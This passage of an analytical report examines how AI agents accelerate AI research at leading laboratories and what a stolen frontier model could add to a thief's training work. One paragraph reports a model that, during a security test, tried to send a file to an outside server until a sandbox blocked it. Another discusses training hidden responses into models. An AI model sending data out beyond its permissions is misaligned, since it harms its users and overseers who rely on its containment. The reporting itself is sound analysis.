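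An agent could instead practise on an emulator like Meta's, or on a small cluster where engineers cause faults on purpose. This would be inexpensive again, but only for faults the emulator can imitate. Such practice would not have revealed the storage bottleneck that Lablup saw only when 60 servers were reading at once.

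## AI assistance in the daily work of laboratories and companies

The leading laboratories already use agents in their daily work, but most of the evidence about that use comes from the laboratories themselves. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

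### How much work agents do

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining code includes files that no person typed. Engineers still direct and review the code.

Anthropic's other figure, which covers research as well as code, uses a scale from Epoch AI, which rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI can automate them. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in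 August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, where no person is involved.

Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Those records omit what people settled in conversation, so the ratings may overstate Claude's contribution. The jump may also exaggerate the change. A task counts as AI-led only once it reaches level 4, so steady progress on many similar tasks could look like a sudden leap.

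OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. In an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI noted that this spending was doubling every month. He took this as a sign that researchers get a lot of value from agents, but not as strong evidence that AI progress will soon sustain its own acceleration. Some of the rise may reflect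 researchers switching to coding agents from ChatGPT, whose use the figures may not count.

Agents at OpenAI still needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May, up from 26% six months earlier, counting only sessions that needed no correction as successes. But a Claude model judged the sessions, and the two companies' tasks differ, so the figures are not comparable. OpenAI's finding on intervention matters more for a new team, because a beginner may not notice when an agent has gone wrong.

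### More code and more finished work

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

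Studies of other companies show the same difference between code and results. He et al. (2026) studied 802 developers and found that they opened pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at 2.09 times the baseline rate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A release can contain more changes than before, so the comparison may understate the gain, but most of the extra code did not become extra releases.

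Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why. If a task takes up a share *p* of the working time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If engineers spend 40% of their time writing code (an invented figure), and AI makes that part eight times faster, the whole job goes 1.54 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the job would go only 1.67 times faster, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

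That result is close to an outside estimate for Anthropic. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up in staff work at about 1.55 times, with low confidence. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. METR (2026) had already warned, after reviewing a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, that small samples and question framing make such answers weak evidence.

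### How much faster the models improve

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. From August to October 2026, it let METR staff examine internal data, including test results for unreleased models. The staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true speedup could be close to 1.3 or 3 times.

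| Who estimated it | What they estimated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Their own output | 4 times (median) |
| Redwood Research | Staff work | About 1.55 times |
| Anthropic staff on Slack, October 2026 | Their own work | Up to 12 times |
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress of its models | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | Progress of its models | 1.7 times |
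| METR, October 2026 | Progress of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| METR, October 2026 | Progress of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure exceeds the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it includes unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate the speed-up because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years.

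METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from adding computing power faster than before. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in one, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year, and without AI the company would still progress 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

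Anthropic's earlier finding may therefore be out of date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the details commercially sensitive. If he is right, knowing how to speed up research with AI has become secret knowledge that a rival could read and use, which would add to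 the know-how barrier even while the agents lower it.

### Agents that look after training runs

Agents could replace scarce experience most directly by helping to keep training runs going. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main channels for getting technical help from other teams, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has made up the difference. Agents also monitored runs much more in August than in January.

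Colleagues usually pass on relational tacit knowledge by answering questions like these. An agent that can read the company's code and records can now answer many of them, which suggests that much of this knowledge was already written down, in scattered files that few people had read. The decline does not show that agents can solve the problems that the support teams found hard.

AI assistance may also lead colleagues to help each other less. One Anthropic employee said work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors" and called each question put to Claude instead of a colleague a lost chance to work together. Junior engineers who stop asking senior colleagues may not learn how those colleagues judge a strange graph. OpenAI and Anthropic have published no evidence on whether this happens.

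Agents catch some mistakes that experienced engineers miss. Anthropic estimates that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs were in a product rather than a training run.

Neither company's account covers moving training software to a new kind of chip, which DeepSeek reportedly failed to do with Huawei's hardware. Neither describes agents deciding whether to stop a run on tens of thousands of accelerators while it is under way. The closest case is Claude's repair of Anthropic's crashing training jobs.

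### Who gains most

The leading laboratories get the best agents first. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included, and outsiders cannot use those. The leaders' agents also work with internal code, logs and failed experiments. A newcomer who rents the same model gets competent engineering help, but without that internal material.

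Laboratories can also afford far more agents. About 30,000 were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of a developer's research budget spent on capital, which would show whether spending on computers is replacing spending on people. Small teams could now make that shift. If the thirteen Arcee employees who worked on Trinity Large had each used $600 of tokens every working day for six months, they would have spent about $1 million, or 5% of the project's budget. At $7,000 a day each, they would have spent $11 million, more than half the budget.

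Most outsiders would not need the most expensive agents. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that many businesses have found they don't need the most advanced model for most tasks, and have turned to cheap Chinese open-weight models for some of them. Four rented Claude agents matched Alibaba's post-training of a small model for about $12,000. If open-weight models continue to lag by the same amount, a team could download an agent as good as those the leaders sell today within about a year. The developer of a hosted model can restrict what customers do with it, and some Claude users objected to the guardrails on Claude Fable 5, but nobody can impose such limits on a model that runs on the user's own machines.

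METR's lower figure for all developers does not necessarily show that AI helps the leaders more. METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A widening gap could also be hard to see in the published lags. Suppose a follower starts four months behind. The leader then moves at twice its old pace, and the follower, with weaker agents, at one and a half times the old pace. A year later, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace, and the follower has reached the leader's 14-month mark, which the leader passed five months earlier. The lag has grown by only one month, less than the differences between published estimates, but the distance has grown from four months of old-pace progress to ten.

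## What a stolen model could contribute as an engineer

A stolen coding model can do some of the work of training the next one, such as writing training software, reading logs and proposing experiments, so a thief may get part of the missing know-how along with the weights. Nobody has observed this. It is an extrapolation from what agents have done for people who legally rented or downloaded the models.

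The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. Alper wrote for Reuters in autumn 2026 that few cases were known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley, had just asked five American companies for data on attempts. The closest recent incident involved Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. Intruders reached some customers' partly built models in October, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first breach to financially motivated criminals. Neither account mentions a frontier laboratory's weights or any attempt to train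 a model with the stolen material.

A thief could use a stolen model as engineering labour, as a source of knowledge about published research, possibly as a record of its developer's private methods, and as a starting point for further training.

### Engineering labour

A stolen model can help as an engineer only if it does useful work on training software and the thief has enough accelerators for both the model and its experiments. The evidence on engineering is good at small scale, where agents have post-trained a small model about as well as its developer did. At Anthropic, Claude led about a quarter of AI research and development by August. Zvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic has since amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. But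 companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing. Anthropic's agents also work with its code and records, so a thief should expect less from the same model.

Nobody has published what it would take to run a stolen frontier model. The scenario AI 2027 assumes the weights take up about 3 terabytes, which would fill about 15 accelerators with 0.2 terabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's B200. Two servers with eight accelerators each would have almost no memory left for the computation, so three servers, or 24 accelerators, are a more realistic minimum. At $3 per accelerator-hour, they cost about $1,700 a day, and one copy of the weights can serve many agents at once.

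OpenAI's figures give a rough estimate of how many accelerators a team would need to run the model. Its median researcher uses about $600 of computing a day at customers' prices. If all of that paid for accelerators at $3 an hour, it would cover about eight running around the clock. Thirteen people, the size of Arcee's core team, would need about 110, or 5% of the cluster that trained Trinity Large. If each used about $7,000 a day, as OpenAI's heaviest users do, they would need more than 1,200. An efficient developer needs fewer, because its prices also cover profit and other costs, but a thief who runs the model inefficiently might need more.

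Experiments usually cost more than the agents, as they did in METR's speedrun tests. Aschenbrenner considers computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck on automated research, according to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a forum summary of his essays. The summary lists several ways around it, including small tests, a few large tests of ideas with huge potential gains, and spending much more researcher time on avoiding bugs. A thief with plenty of machine labour but few chips could try the last. For example, an agent that checked every line might have caught the number format that slowed Upstage's training without using the cluster.

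In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, much of it in older chips that are harder to use. Agents and experiments would compete for the same scarce machines. The scenario still forecasts that stealing a model called Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. This is a guess about an invented model, but it gives the argument a number to test.

### Knowledge of published research

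Arcee spent about two months looking for published methods it could trust, and still began without the penalty for uneven loads that DeepSeek had described. A model trained on the same reports might have pointed out the omission on the first day. To be useful, it must recall details accurately and recognise which ones apply to the thief's design.

This knowledge costs very little to use. RAND's price for running a model was under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the model can read a 40,000-token technical report for less than 20 cents, and 500 such reports for less than $100.

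A stolen model would add little knowledge of published work, because open-weight models are trained on much of the same public text. Closed models do recall more, judging by Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Trinity Large on a broad test of knowledge, but any agent with internet access can look up what it doesn't recall.

### Methods absorbed from company documents

Banerjee allows that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might have absorbed some of the company's methods. He says the same of a model that keeps training on new data while in use (online learning). AI 2027's scenario includes such a model, which its developer updates every day.

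A reader replied to Banerjee that laboratories probably do not put their methods into the training data, and that a model might not reproduce them even if they did. No developer has said publicly whether it trains models on its own methods. A company that sells a model has good reason to leave its secrets out of the training data, since any customer might come across them. That reason is weaker for models that only employees use, which are also the models a thief would most want.

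The thief could then tell real methods from plausible inventions only by experiment. Marin's trial runs used about 1% of the computing power of its main run. For a run the size of Trinity Large's, 1% is about 16,000 accelerator-hours, or roughly $50,000. Testing 20 supposed secrets this way would cost about $1 million, and a team that could not design good trials might reject real methods.

A thief who can take the weights may already know the secrets, which Dean considers easier to steal. In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies follow the leading company's methods for years before they take a model. Russia also steals secrets in the scenario, but gains little because it has no large AI project. Real internal documents are already at risk. Zvi reports in *AI #192* that friendly hackers testing security got into Anthropic's Slack, where staff discuss their work, through flaws in other companies'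 software.

### A starting point for further training

A thief could train the stolen model further, as Cursor did with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The thief would need software that could handle the model's design, suitable training tasks, and programs to grade the results. This can take relatively little compute. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took about 5.5% of the accelerator-hours used to pretrain V3, or three days on the cluster that trained V3. But DeepSeek began with a model that had never had any reinforcement learning. A thief would probably have the finished model, whose developer has already made the easier improvements.

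The stolen model could also produce training text for a new one. Distillation would work better for the thief than for customers, because the thief would see the model's full reasoning and next-token probabilities, which customers usually can't. The developer also couldn't cut off the thief's access.

Rivals already get part of this benefit without stealing weights. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the data. Toner's testimony was more sceptical. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct extraction may be simple enough to stop, but stopping rivals from buying other people's conversations with a model is harder.

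Neither further training nor distillation teaches a team to carry out a large pretraining run.

### What the copy would lack

The model would have no experience with the thief's cluster. It may know ByteDance's published methods for finding a faulty machine, but not which of the thief's machines have failed before or how the thief's storage behaves when 60 servers read from it at once. It could learn by working there and keeping notes, which helped agents reproduce research papers. On a large cluster, though, each lesson takes up time on thousands of accelerators. If the thief has Huawei chips, the model might also know mostly about Nvidia's.

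The original data and tools would also be missing. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, ran into this problem with an open-weight model from Alibaba, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). During a security test, the model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing, and Cohere's sandbox blocked the attempt. Cohere found the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. It could not tell whether the behaviour was left over from training or deliberate, and said that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could. Outside researchers thought a leftover was more likely. Cohere sells competing models, so it has an interest in the story, but the difficulty of tracing the cause is real. With Ai2's fully open models, an engineer could at least search the training data for one.

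A thief would have more reason to worry than Cohere did. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a hidden response into its model to recognise a stolen copy. A thief therefore could not safely publish the model or sell access to it, and could not ask outsiders for help with its faults, as users of open-weight models do.

Someone must also decide when the model's whole approach has failed, which agents rarely did in tests. An experienced team could make that judgement, but a team that stole a model because it had no experienced staff would gain engineering ability without being able to supervise it.

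Finally, a stolen model becomes outdated. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Zvi describes as apparently a large leap, only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. A stolen copy of Argon would have been a copy of Google's second-best model within two weeks. In AI 2027, the Chinese government expects only one chance to steal a model, because the company will then improve its security. It therefore has to choose between taking a weaker model now and waiting for a better one. Banerjee, however, would not be surprised if thieves had many chances.

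### The same team with an open-weight model

Any team can legally download the best open-weight model available, and new ones appear every few months. Moonshot AI, for example, has already followed Kimi K3 with K3.1. A stolen model's contribution is therefore only the help it gives beyond what the best open-weight model would provide.

| Contribution | What an open-weight model already supplies | What the theft adds |
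|---|---|---|
| Engineering labour | Competent work, some months behind the best | More reliable work on hard tasks, until open models catch up |
| Published research | Nearly all of it, with internet access | Somewhat better recall |
| Internal methods | None of the closed developer's own | Perhaps some, if the developer trained on them |
| Further training | A legal starting point, often with a published design | A stronger starting point and the model's full reasoning |

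How much better a stolen model would be as an engineer than an open one depends on the test. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did clearly worse than an older Claude model. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot AI's claim that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The gap is probably real, because Moonshot also says that K3 trails the best closed models overall, and open developers' own tests tend to understate the gap.

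A simple calculation turns the gap into time. Suppose the stolen model makes the thief's research *s* times as fast as it would be without AI, and the best open-weight model makes it *o* times as fast. Open-weight models then improve steadily and match the stolen one after *L* months. The advantage starts at *s* − *o* and shrinks to zero, so its average is half that, and the theft gains

(*s* − *o*) × *L* / 2

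months of progress at the old pace. The table sets *o* at 1.3, an invented figure, and *L* at six months, which is within the measured range.

| Source of the speed-up | Stolen model's speed-up | Gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's guess for a thief with Agent-1 | 1.5 | 0.6 months |
| METR's rough estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic, October 2026 | 1.7 | 1.2 months |
| Banerjee's imagined research model | 5 | 11 months |

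The calculation assumes that the thief uses the model at full speed from the first day. In AI 2027, the Chinese company has to scramble to get the stolen model running efficiently. If that took two of the six months, the thief would lose more than half of the gain, because the advantage is largest at the start. But the calculation may understate the gain, since a thief who used the head start to build a better model would keep part of the advantage after open-weight models caught up.

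Stealing an unreleased model is worth more, because open-weight models take longer to match it. If a laboratory keeps a model private for three months, *L* rises from six months to nine and the gain grows by half. Most teams can rent a released model, which is cheaper than stealing it. At the median OpenAI researcher's rate, renting would cost a team of Arcee's size about $1 million over six months, so a theft could save it at most roughly that much on engineering labour. A theft would matter more to a team that the developer refuses to serve.

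*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, takes the opposite view. It warns that a thief could replicate a model's capabilities without doing the underlying research, and could "erase potentially years of technological advantage". The first claim is true of the stolen model itself, which works as soon as the thief can run it. The second is harder to support while anyone can download a model less than a year behind the best. It would hold only if the stolen model were several times better at research than any model the public can obtain, which is also the case Situational Awareness warns about.
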